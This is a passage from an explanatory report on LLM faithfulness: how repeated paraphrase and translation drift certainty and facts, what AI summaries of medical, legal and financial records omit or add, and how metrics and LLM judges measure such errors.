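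After five paraphrases, 40% of the sentences had been strengthened. The first paraphrase strengthened about 20%, and the next four added an average of about five percentage points each. If every paraphrase had strengthened 20% of the sentences still intact, the total would have been about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

The difference between the two kinds of text may arise because the X-ray sentences had more hedges to lose. They contained 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific sentences. Belem and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

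*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, November 2026) is more reassuring about hedges. The researchers had one LLM rephrase a passage in each of 300 hospital admission records. They then made a second copy of each record in which the same passage also mentioned, as an unconfirmed possibility, a diagnosis that appeared nowhere else in the record. Other LLMs read both versions and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay.

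The main model, Gemma 4 26B, repeated the planted diagnosis in 24.6% of its summaries when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The difference was not statistically significant. When the model repeated the diagnosis, it nearly always kept the doubt, and at most 0.6% of all the summaries presented the diagnosis as confirmed.

This does not contradict the X-ray results, because Liu and colleagues tested one restatement after the planted diagnosis entered the record, not five, and sorted diagnoses only into confirmed, possible and absent. Belem and colleagues would count a change from "could" to "probably" as an increase in certainty, but Liu and colleagues would not.

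A diagnosis can also cause harm when a summary presents it only as a possibility. A doctor who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries judged that only 14 of the planted diagnoses were unsupported by the record. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summary, and the doctor thought five of them would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The usual automatic scores for summary quality did not detect the problem.

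Liu and colleagues also found that AI wording did no measurable harm by itself. The final summaries were about as close to the doctors' own whether notes copied from earlier in the record kept their original wording or were rephrased by an LLM. Inserting AI-written summaries of earlier notes did make the final summaries worse. When inserted text made up half the record, their accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower, on a five-point scale, than with copied snippets of human text. The AI's selection of content seems to have mattered more than its wording.

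### Longer chains and repeated edits

Repeated rewriting can change facts as well as certainty. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small LLMs translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item said that a lorry driver "has been fined" after slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. When the other language was Thai, a bus received a $50,000 fine in the tenth version. In the hundredth, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after an explosion.

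Translation through French, German or Dutch did far less damage than translation through Thai. Longer routes did even more damage. When each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German before returning to English, only about 5% of the checked facts matched the original after ten rounds. That is 50 translations, many more than a real document is likely to go through, and the models were very small by current standards, with only seven or eight billion parameters. The experiment is therefore better evidence that errors accumulate than of how fast they accumulate today.

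Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested stronger models on work that people might hand to an assistant. For example, a model might split an organization's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then merge them again. A perfect model would recover the original document. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content.

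About 80% of the damage came from occasional large failures, in which a single round trip lowered the score by at least ten points out of 100. A document could therefore stay intact through several edits and then lose a section in the next, so someone who checks only the first few versions learns little about the later ones. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly altered it, and alterations are probably harder for a reader to notice.

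Laban and colleagues scored content, not certainty, and their documents included recipes, subtitles and computer code. Their edits also reorganized the text more than a paraphrase does. The 25% figure is not an error rate for summaries. It may already be too high for current models, since OpenAI's scores on this test rose from 14.7 to 71.5 out of 100 between models released 16 months apart.

### Does a lower temperature help?

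Temperature is a setting that controls how random an LLM's word choices are. At temperature T, the system raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values favour the most likely tokens. In the extreme case, called greedy decoding and usually written as T = 0, the system always picks the most likely token.

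Lowering a model's temperature makes its output more predictable, but this helps preserve a hedge only if the hedge is the most likely next word. Suppose a model paraphrasing "The drug may be effective" has written "The treatment" and assigns a probability of 60% to "is" and 40% to "may". At a temperature of 1, it keeps the hedge 40% of the time. At 0.5, the probabilities are squared to 0.36 and 0.16 and then rescaled, so it keeps the hedge about 31% of the time. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, it never keeps the hedge. If "may" had been more likely than "is", greedy decoding would have kept it every time.

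Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that LLMs broaden research findings, suggest lowering the temperature to reduce this. Mohamed and colleagues' results appear to support the suggestion. When Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated 30 news articles between English and French, factual accuracy kept falling at a temperature of 1, but at a temperature close to zero it slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady.

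Belem and colleagues found the opposite for certainty. Their main results used a temperature of 1, with the least likely tokens excluded. When they switched to greedy decoding for the scientific sentences, distortion rose by 9% to 20% depending on the model, and most of the additional changes were increases in certainty. The invented example above shows how this could happen. If a model is slightly more likely to produce confident wording than cautious wording when sampling, it will produce the confident wording every time under greedy decoding.

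The findings can all be correct because they concern different properties of a text. Peters and Chin-Yee examined how widely a claim applies, Mohamed and colleagues checked facts, and Belem and colleagues compared certainty. A text can also stay stable through repeated rewriting and still be unfaithful to the original. If the first translation drops "may" and later ones change nothing, the error remains.

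Most chatbot users can't change the temperature, but the advice does conflict for someone who has to pick one setting. Nobody appears to have scored the same outputs for breadth, factual accuracy and certainty at several temperatures, which would show whether a middle value helps with all three. Until then, lowering the temperature is a reasonable way to limit random errors in a long chain of rewrites, but it does little to protect hedges.

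### Asking the model to keep the doubt

Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another, to their prompts for rewriting scientific sentences: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news-style rewrites.

Only the instruction about certainty removed most of the bias toward confident wording. The other two reduced distortion somewhat, but certainty still increased more often than it decreased. Asking a model to preserve a specific property seems to work better than asking for accuracy in general, which backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's test.

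Even so, about 40% of the sentences changed in certainty, with increases and decreases now roughly equal. This balance improves the average but does little for an individual reader. If rewriting turns one patient's "possible" tumour into a definite one, an overly cautious report for another patient doesn't correct that error.

Belem and colleagues suggest having a second system compare each rewrite with its source and reject any that change the certainty, but they did not test this. When a text is rewritten repeatedly, a simpler precaution is to make each new version from the source text instead of the previous version. Claude 4.5 Haiku would still have made about 20% of the X-ray sentences too certain, but there would have been no reason to expect that share to rise to 40%.

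## What summaries of court and patient records leave out or add

Checking AI output against its source is easy when the source is a sentence or an abstract, but much harder when it is a patient's entire hospital record or all of a witness's sworn testimony. An AI summary of such a record can get every fact it includes right and still lead a doctor or lawyer to the wrong decision by leaving out a fact the decision depended on.

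### Why records are harder to summarize than papers

Summarizing a patient's record mostly means deciding what to leave out. The record has many authors, none of whom wrote for someone reading it from start to finish. It also lacks a research paper's single argument and an abstract that picks out the main findings. For *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) collected the notes from 5,000 stays at an academic hospital, which came to 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per stay. An LLM then compared the notes with the summaries that doctors had written at the time. By its count, only about 6% of the sentences appeared directly in a summary, and about 30% more were related to something in it.

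*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) used nine depositions, which are transcripts of testimony that witnesses give under oath before a trial. The transcripts averaged about 3,760 lines.

Facts relevant to one decision may be far apart in a record. An old clinic letter may mention an allergy, while the reaction that confirms it appears only in a nurse's note. Later entries also correct earlier ones without deleting them. A doctor suspects pneumonia on Monday, a scan rules it out on Wednesday, and both notes stay in the record. A witness may give one date on page 40 of a deposition and take it back on page 210. The summarizing system has to identify which entry is still valid. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025), physicians rated 93.1% of AI summaries as clinically useful,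 but only 62.1% as effective at bringing out ambiguous or inconsistent entries.

Which details matter also depends on the reader. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians in San Diego on AI summaries of patients' records. One physician, who wanted to know about a patient's colonoscopy, complained that the summary listed hay fever, bunions, chickenpox and infertility. An allergist would have wanted to know about the hay fever. The tool used the same instructions for every department, and Kahl and colleagues think this caused some of the omissions, because emergency doctors and family doctors look for different things.

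### A true summary and a wrong prescription

In this invented hospital record, the entry from day 5 cancels the one from day 2.

| Day | Author | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency doctor | Fast, irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation). |
| 2 | Cardiologist | Start apixaban, a blood thinner, to prevent a stroke. |
| 4 | Nurse | Black stools overnight. |
| 5 | Stomach specialist | Bleeding ulcer. Stop apixaban. Clinic to decide in six weeks whether to restart. |
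| 7 | Ward doctor | Heart rate under control. Fit to go home. |

Suppose an AI summary reads, "The patient came in with atrial fibrillation. On day 2, a cardiologist started apixaban to prevent a stroke. The patient's heart rate came under control, and the patient went home on day 7."

All three sentences are true and supported by the record. A week later, the patient asks the family doctor for more apixaban. With only the summary, the doctor would probably prescribe it, because a patient with atrial fibrillation may have a stroke without a blood thinner. A doctor who had read the whole record would refuse, because the drug could make the ulcer bleed again.

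The summary is not bad for every purpose, though. Someone who only wanted to know whether the heart rate had settled would miss nothing.

### How often clinical summaries add and omit

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed count in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They tested 18 setups, mostly different prompts for GPT-4, on 25 mock consultations each, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the consultation transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. Asgari and colleagues called an unsupported statement a hallucination, and an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

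| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The 1.47% hallucination rate is a share of the note, while the 3.45% omission rate is a share of everything said in the consultation, so the two are not directly comparable. Since consultations include greetings and small talk, the notes must have lacked more than 3.45% of the medically relevant sentences. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

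About 30% of the hallucinations negated a medically relevant fact from the consultation. Most of these errors were in the treatment plan, where a colleague might act on them.

The averages also combine prompts with very different results. As one prompt was revised over four versions to add instructions such as recording important negative findings, major omissions in 25 notes fell from 61 to zero. When GPT-4 was made to break the consultation into separate facts before writing the note, it produced 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations, compared with 24 and 4 for an ordinary structured prompt. The best results may be too optimistic, because the team revised and tested its prompts on the same consultations. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product had used the earliest prompts. The consultations were also short, at about 110 sentences each, a fifth of the length of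 the average hospital stay's record in Lin and colleagues' collection.

Error rates look much higher when researchers count the summaries with errors instead of the sentences with errors. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarize doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Only a third of the summaries had no errors, while 47% omitted something relevant, 42% contained a hallucination and 10% contradicted the note.

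Of the 48 hallucinations, 15 were guesses at words that the hospital had removed from the notes to protect patients' privacy. These guesses would not happen in normal use. Another 11 were details of follow-up care that the notes did not mention, such as appointments with specialists. These are more worrying because a patient could wait for an appointment that nobody has booked.

An emergency physician rated the potential harm of each error from 0 (none) to 7 (death), and the average was 0.57. Three errors scored 4 or more. One summary left out that staff had activated the emergency stroke team, another left out an eye pressure measurement, and a third summary changed a migraine to vertigo "likely due to a stroke". Omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42, whereas Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations more serious. Harmless guesses at the removed words may have lowered the average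 for hallucinations.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a checklist for researchers who test medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. The range is probably this wide partly because some studies counted sentences and others counted documents.

In San Diego, 46 of the physicians' comments on 147 summaries concerned missing information, and only five concerned hallucinations or other wrong statements. Physicians chose what to comment on, so these counts are not error rates. The tool ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, and it often did not receive the relevant notes. But it also missed facts in notes that it did receive, including one patient's assessment for a kidney transplant. One of the five wrong statements described the narrowing of a heart valve as "moderate" when the cardiology note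 described it as "severe", a difference that can decide whether a patient needs a new valve.

Lin and colleagues tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 25 hospital stays. A separate system picked out the ten most likely omissions from each summary, and two clinicians judged whether each was meaningful. Both clinicians confirmed at least one meaningful omission in 24 of the 25 summaries. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary and both confirmed 2.8, so they disagreed on about half.

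The clinicians may have been too willing to confirm omissions, and the study included no decoys to check for this. It also had no doctor-written summaries for comparison, and those might have lacked important facts too.

### Why readers miss omissions

A reader can check an added statement by looking for it in the record. But to find an omission, the reader has to read the whole record, decide what matters and then see whether the summary includes it, by which point they hardly need the summary.

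In *CARE* (2026), a preliminary study based on 75 clinician reviews, clinicians working without help caught 50.4% of the omissions in AI summaries. When a tool marked likely omissions, they found 60.3% themselves, and the tool's marks brought the total to 79.0%.

The number of omissions researchers find also depends on how they look. Lin and colleagues' system had learned from thousands of doctor-written summaries which sentences doctors tend to include. When a general-purpose LLM chose the candidate omissions instead, both clinicians confirmed an omission in only 12 of the same 25 summaries. A low omission rate may therefore just reflect a less thorough search.

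### How doctors' own summaries compare

Doctors also forget things, so a fair test compares their summaries with the AI's. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) did this for 292 patients who left a Dutch university hospital in one week of April 2025. GPT-4o wrote a second summary for each patient from the hospital's records. Two clinicians then rated both versions without knowing which was which.

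The AI summaries scored lower than the physicians' for completeness (a median of 4.5 out of 5, against 5.0) and higher for conciseness. Correctness did not differ significantly. Both raters said they would trust 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI summaries. They both rejected nine AI summaries and none of the physicians'.

Twenty AI summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Half of these left out the course of the illness, nearly half left out the plan for further care, and a quarter left out details of medication. The AI summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' averaged 204, which probably explains why the AI summaries scored better for conciseness and worse for completeness.

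The raters reported no hallucinations, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because the raters did not have the patients' full records. Without those records, they could hardly have recognized a plausible but invented detail, and they could notice a missing fact only if the other summary included it or the gap was obvious.

In *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* (Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues, 2026), ten primary care doctors rated discharge reports for 120 patients at a Spanish hospital. Reports by GPT-4.1 averaged 8.14 out of 10, and those by hospital physicians averaged 7.30. The AI reports recorded family history better and separated the main diagnosis from the others more clearly. The physicians' reports often contained unexplained acronyms and lacked useful advice for after discharge.

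The size of this advantage is uncertain because the raters knew which reports came from the AI, only one of them scored each pair, and the hospital had developed the tool with a technology company. The format may also have helped, since GPT-4.1 followed a template with a section for each topic, which makes gaps easier to avoid, while the Dutch tool wrote a short narrative.

Even these raters scored the physicians' reports higher on allergies, 2.69 to 2.46 out of 3. GPT-4.1 tended to use stock phrases that did not make clear whether anyone had checked for allergies. "No known allergies" can mean that the patient reported none or that nobody asked, and a doctor needs to know which before prescribing penicillin.

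Older tests were less favourable to AI. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), physicians' notes scored higher than AI notes for completeness, correctness and patient safety. But when Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes of mock consultations, the clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's and fewer omissions.

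In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), raters scored the AI summary higher than the clinicians' in 25 of 70 simulated cases. One AI summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medicine to "worsening control". According to the record, the dose rose because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and the repeat blood test had not yet happened. The invented reason made the patient's diabetes look worse than anyone knew it to be.

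### Depositions, judgments and contracts

There is much less evidence on legal records. Farzi and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey, write that researchers have largely overlooked summaries of depositions and court transcripts. Their paper demonstrates software for checking deposition summaries but does not measure how often the summaries contain errors.

An AI summary of testimony added a detail when it valued a "life insurance policy" at $10 million. The testimony gave only the amount and did not specify life insurance. The error could lead a lawyer to pursue the wrong money, because life insurance pays out when someone dies, whereas liability insurance covers claims by people the policyholder has harmed.

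Farzi and colleagues also mention a 2024 study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated more than 17% of the time, but those tools answer legal questions instead of summarizing a given document.

In 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission had the AI model Llama 2 summarize five public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. The AI summaries scored 47%, and those by the commission's staff scored 81%. The comparison is now only of historical interest because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and five documents are very few.

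Hospital error rates can't substitute for the missing error rates on legal summaries, because doctors broadly agree on what a discharge summary should contain, while the importance of a sentence in a deposition depends on what the parties dispute. A sound test would have lawyers read the whole transcript and list the facts that matter to a particular claim before they see any summary. For a contract, the list would include exceptions and deadlines. Without error rates from such tests, a lawyer can reasonably use an AI summary to decide which pages to read first, but not which to skip.

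### When a summary changes the decision

An omission matters most if it leads someone to decide differently. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in financial documents, using the management's discussion from 300 quarterly reports by large US companies and 297 transcripts of calls in which executives discuss results with investors. GPT-5.4-mini summarized each document in about 4% or 5% of its original length. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 then each rated the outlook for the company's shares as good, bad or neutral, once from the original and once from the summary.

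Using a summary instead of the original changed the models' verdicts for 31.5% of the reports and 24.9% of the calls. Some verdicts would have changed anyway because the models are not perfectly consistent, but running the models on the original again changed only 7.0% of the verdicts for reports and 5.7% for calls.

Lost context was one reason summaries changed verdicts. Facts that qualify a headline result, such as caveats and comparisons, made up 25% of the facts in the reports but only 9% of those in the summaries. Lee and colleagues restored the missing context to the summaries that had changed a verdict. For reports, this brought back the original verdict in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of routine or random facts. Most of the verdicts stayed changed, so lost context explains only some of the changes.

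Telling the model to keep the caveats and comparisons with each point also reduced the share of changed verdicts, from 31.5% to 21.2% for reports but only from 24.9% to 22.1% for calls, where the summaries had lost less context to begin with. Even when summaries were lengthened to 40 bullet points, verdicts changed much more often than they did on rereading.

A changed verdict may not be a worse one, and the main experiment did not compare the verdicts with how the shares later performed. A separate test in a commercial forecasting product compared forecasts with later returns. The correlation between them was about an eighth lower with ordinary summaries than with the full documents, but 8.3% higher with summaries that an AI agent had checked against the original. Shortening a document can therefore also improve forecasts.

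Summaries of medical and legal records probably fail in the same way as the financial ones. In the invented hospital record, the order to stop apixaban limits what an earlier entry means, and the financial summaries tended to lose facts of that kind. The percentages are much less likely to carry over. An investment verdict weighs many signals, and a small shift can move a company from neutral to good. A prescription or a court deadline may depend on a single fact, so most omissions will not affect the decision, but a few will reverse it.

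The readers in this experiment were also small AI models. Unlike a doctor or lawyer, they could not go back to the original. But Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alessa and colleagues, which found that AI-written content can change people's decisions too, in this case about what to buy.

A direct test in medicine would give some doctors the full record and others only the summary, then compare what they prescribe. Few studies of medical summaries have examined how they affect care. Of the 30 studies in the review that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites, only one analysed the risks to patients.

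## How faithfulness to the source is measured

The error rate reported for AI translations or summaries depends on the method used to find errors. The most trusted method is to have trained readers compare each translation or summary with its source, but this is slow and expensive, and the readers often disagree. Researchers have therefore developed automatic methods, but each tends to miss particular kinds of error.

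### Marking errors by hand

MQM is the most detailed of the common methods for scoring translations by hand. Annotators get the source text, the translation and a set of guidelines. They highlight each error, assign it a category such as omission or grammar, and grade it as major or minor. A formula then turns their marks into a penalty. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, a study from Apple, uses the standard version:

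penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × punctuation errors

Under this formula, a translation of the tenant rule with three misspellings and a missing article gets four penalty points, if all four errors are minor. The version that says a tenant "must leave once" the landlord has given notice gets five for its single major error. The dangerous translation therefore scores only slightly worse than the untidy one, and two more misspellings would reverse the order. Some versions of MQM, including Elsayed's, add a "critical" grade with a heavier penalty. Anyone checking whether a translation is safe to use should still read the list of serious errors, because the total doesn't show whether there are any.

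A simpler method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), leaves out the error categories. Annotators mark the errors and their severity, then score the whole translation from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes guidelines in which 33 means flawed and 66 means good.

Annotators often disagree about what counts as an error. The Apple team compared three independent rounds of MQM annotation of the same translations, from English into German and from Chinese into English. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, was well below 0.667 for the scores. Many researchers treat that value as the minimum for even a tentative conclusion, though the team suggests it may be unrealistic for such a subjective task. Still, the errors that two annotators highlighted matched with an F1 of only 0.51, where 1 would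 mean they had found the same errors, and the F1 for omissions was 0.36.

### Comparing words and meanings

Word-overlap scores compare a restatement with a reference, usually a human-written translation or summary. BLEU measures how many of the restatement's words and short phrases occur in the reference, ROUGE mainly measures how many of the reference's words and phrases occur in the restatement, and chrF compares strings of characters. All three are fast and repeatable and need little computing power, but they measure wording instead of meaning.

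The simplest word-overlap score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. The table shows this score for two restatements of the rule "A tenant may not be evicted unless the landlord has given 30 days' written notice."

| Restatement | Shared words | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant may be evicted unless the landlord has given 30 days' written notice. | 14 | 97% |
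| Before evicting a tenant, the landlord must give 30 days' notice in writing. | 7 | 50% |

The first restatement has lost the word "not" and reverses the rule. The second is faithful, but it scores about half as well.

Embedding scores can match words that differ in form, such as "writing" and "written". A neural network converts each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. BERTScore, a common example, pairs each word with its closest match in the other text and averages the similarities. But when a restatement drops the word "not", every other word still has a nearly perfect match, so the score barely falls.

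Learned metrics such as COMET estimate the score a human annotator would give, and each has its own scale. In Xuan and Kit's test, the same GPT-4o translations scored 69.42 on xCOMET-XL and 75.88 on another learned metric, so a score means little without the name of the metric.

These methods are better at identifying terrible translations than at ranking good ones. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared automatic scores with expert ratings of translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician. For a text whose translations varied widely in quality, BERTScore had a correlation of 0.85 with the experts' ratings. For another text, whose translations averaged 95.2 out of 100, no automatic score correlated significantly with the experts' ratings. A few disastrous translations in a test set can therefore make a metric look more reliable than it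 is. Lavie and colleagues report that automatic raters can also give good scores to fluent text that has nothing to do with the source.

Back-translation allows someone to check a translation into a language they can't read. A second system or person translates the text back, and the checker compares the result with the original by eye or with one of these scores. However, two errors can cancel out. If a criminal charge of battery is translated into Spanish as *batería*, which means an electrical battery, it may well come back as "battery", and the checker will find nothing wrong. The return translation can also introduce errors of its own. Back-translation also tends to favour literal wording, as Anyaegbuna and colleagues' results suggest.

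### Checking one statement at a time

Entailment models don't need a reference. Developers train them on pairs of texts to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. SummaC, a method built on such a model, compares each sentence of a summary with the sentences of the source to find the strongest support. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, such methods can catch a swapped name or a lost "not", but altered quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order are harder to detect.

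Sentence-by-sentence checks can also go wrong when the evidence is scattered across a document. In the invented hospital record, the day 2 entry fully supports the statement that a cardiologist started apixaban, the blood thinner. A check can pass that statement without accounting for day 5, when a specialist stopped the drug. The same check may fail a true statement that combines two entries, because neither entry supports it alone.

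One sentence can also contain both true and false information, so some methods first have an LLM split the summary into short claims. For each claim, the system finds the relevant passages in the source, and an entailment model or an LLM decides whether they support it. The result is supported-claim precision:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

The AI summary of the hospital record makes six claims: the patient came in with atrial fibrillation, a cardiologist started apixaban, it was started on day 2, it was meant to prevent a stroke, the heart rate came under control, and the patient went home on day 7. The record supports all six, so the summary's precision is 6/6, or 100%.

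Precision can't reveal what a summary leaves out. To measure that, someone has to list the facts in the source that the reader needs:

coverage = critical facts that the summary conveys correctly ÷ all critical facts on the list

A doctor might list five facts that a patient's summary should include: the atrial fibrillation, the start of apixaban, the order to stop it because of a bleeding ulcer, the controlled heart rate, and the discharge. If the summary omits only the order to stop, it conveys four of the five facts, so its coverage is 80%, even though that order would keep the family doctor from prescribing apixaban again. If the order counts for six points and the other facts for one each, coverage falls to 4/10, or 40%, but the result then depends on who chose the weights.

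Precision also depends on how finely the LLM splits the text. The LLM could count the sentence about the cardiologist as one claim instead of three. The summary would then have four claims instead of six, and one false claim would reduce precision to 75% instead of 83%. Adding safe, trivial statements can also raise a summary's precision.

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found high accuracy combined with low coverage in patent summaries from several models, particularly BART and Pegasus, which both predate ChatGPT. Their summaries invented nothing but left out key technical details or claims.

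Question answering can test for both unsupported claims and omissions. A system writes questions based on one text, answers them from both texts and compares the answers. Questions based on the summary, such as "When did the patient go home?", test whether the source supports the summary. Questions based on the source, such as "Should the patient keep taking apixaban?", can expose an omission. QuestEval, one of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested, uses both kinds of question. But the check can only find problems that its questions cover, and a crude comparison may treat "stopped" and "discontinued" as different answers.

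### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the source text, the restatement and written instructions, and returns a score, a list of errors or a verdict, often with reasons. It can carry out almost any of the checks above, and researchers can limit it to a narrow question, as Belem and colleagues did for certainty. Its results depend heavily on the model and the instructions, and the evidence on how well it matches human annotators is mixed.

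The Apple team gave four LLMs an adapted version of the annotators' own guidelines. On the MQM scores, the LLMs mostly agreed with the annotators less than the annotators agreed with one another, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well as a human on Chinese-to-English translations. The LLMs were particularly poor at finding omissions. Their F1 with human annotators ranged from 0.06 to 0.30, below the already low 0.36 between humans.

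In one case, about 60% of translations from English into Egyptian Arabic were instead in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. The instructions said to give the wrong variety a score of zero, and the human annotators did. The LLMs had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores, apparently because the meaning was accurate.

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from Yandex, the Russian technology company. Three professional linguists marked the errors in 600 translations from English into Russian. The researchers used two of the linguists as the standard, and the third scored an F1 of 45.5 out of 100 against them. A system that combined the output of three LLMs scored 52.1 against the same standard, at about a twentieth of the cost. It found 82% of the serious errors, compared with 65% for the third linguist. It was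 worse at using MQM scores to choose the better of two translations, and was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the linguist.

The two studies are compatible because the Apple team used one set of instructions for each annotation method, while Popov and colleagues tried many designs and combined the best. Popov's team apparently chose among the designs using the same 600 translations, which may have inflated the final result, although they also tested a single-model version on five other language pairs. In their experiments with GPT-5.2 as the judge, F1 scores ranged from 27.0 to 39.3 depending on the instructions. Adding worked examples based on poorer annotations reduced the best score to 37.0. A company that writes a quick prompt for an LLM judge shouldn't expect it to be as accurate as the combined system.

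In an earlier round of the WMT competition, Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic methods of rating translations. LLM-based methods were best at ranking whole translation systems, but older scores based on text overlap or embeddings, such as chrF and BERTScore, did better on individual passages. The researchers call this second result surprising and do not fully explain it. A hospital choosing a product needs to compare whole systems, while a patient with one discharge sheet needs to know whether that particular translation is faithful. The latest round, WMT (2026), focuses on systems that can judge a translation in context.

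### Two judges of the same legal translations

*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (Mahadi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI models apply the law, using 199 multiple-choice questions from Bangladesh's bar exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the questions from Bangla into English, and two LLM judges checked each translation against the original. Gemini 3.6 Flash flagged a major or critical error in 25 of 177 items (14.1%), while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite flagged 3 of 176 (1.7%).

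The researchers edited the other 22 items to test the judges. In 16, they replaced an answer option with a clearly wrong one. The first judge flagged all 16, but the second flagged only three. The remaining six had harmless edits, and the first judge flagged one while the second flagged none.

The second judge's low count is therefore poor evidence that the translations were good. If it catches only three in 16 errors here too, and raises no false alarms, the 1.7% of items it flagged would imply that about 9% contain errors. The first judge may flag too many items. If it wrongly flags one in six sound items, it would flag about 17% of a flawless set, more than the 14.1% it actually flagged. But six items are far too few to establish that rate, whose confidence interval reaches 56%.

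Some evidence suggests that the first judge detected a real problem. When the researchers restored the edited items and counted its flags across all 199, all 29 were on questions from the 2022 exam. Random false alarms would almost certainly have affected the 2023 questions too. But no legal expert reviewed the translations, so the true error rate is unknown. This uncertainty had little effect on the study's results, because removing the 25 unedited items that the first judge had flagged changed the English estimates by at most 2.1 percentage points. It would matter much more to a court that relied on either judge to approve translations.

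### When most flags are false alarms

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of unfaithful sentences (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of faithful ones (its specificity). If it checks 1,000 sentences, of which 5% are unfaithful, it will flag 40 of the 50 unfaithful sentences and 95 of the 950 faithful ones, so about 70% of its flags will be false alarms.

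| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful sentences | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Faithful sentences | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, about 30%, are correct. On a test set where half the sentences are unfaithful, 89% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 89% figure, but most flags would be wrong for a customer whose documents are mostly faithful.

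The detector can still save work. A reviewer who reads only the 135 flagged sentences, instead of all 1,000, finds 40 of the 50 errors. But the other ten remain in unflagged sentences, which is a serious risk if one of them is a wrong dose.

The same arithmetic affects leaderboards that rank models by faithfulness. Vectara's hallucination leaderboard has models summarize the same set of documents and uses an automatic detector to estimate how many summaries contain unsupported content. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding uses LLM judges to check whether a model's answers are supported by a document supplied with the question. If a leaderboard counted flags from the detector above without correction, a model with 1% unfaithful output would show a rate of 10.7% and a model with 5% would show 13.5%, making a fivefold difference in unfaithful output look minor.

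Both leaderboards mainly test for unsupported content. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps an exception in a contract or an instruction to stop a drug, and no evidence about its translations. Whether a model's citations point to the right passages is a separate question.

### Testing the methods on summaries

Nguyen and colleagues tested automatic evaluation methods on seven collections of summaries that people had already rated, including one they built themselves, PatentSumEval. It contains 180 summaries generated by six models from 30 patents. Three master's students in computer science and engineering, who could follow the technology but weren't patent lawyers, rated each summary for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.

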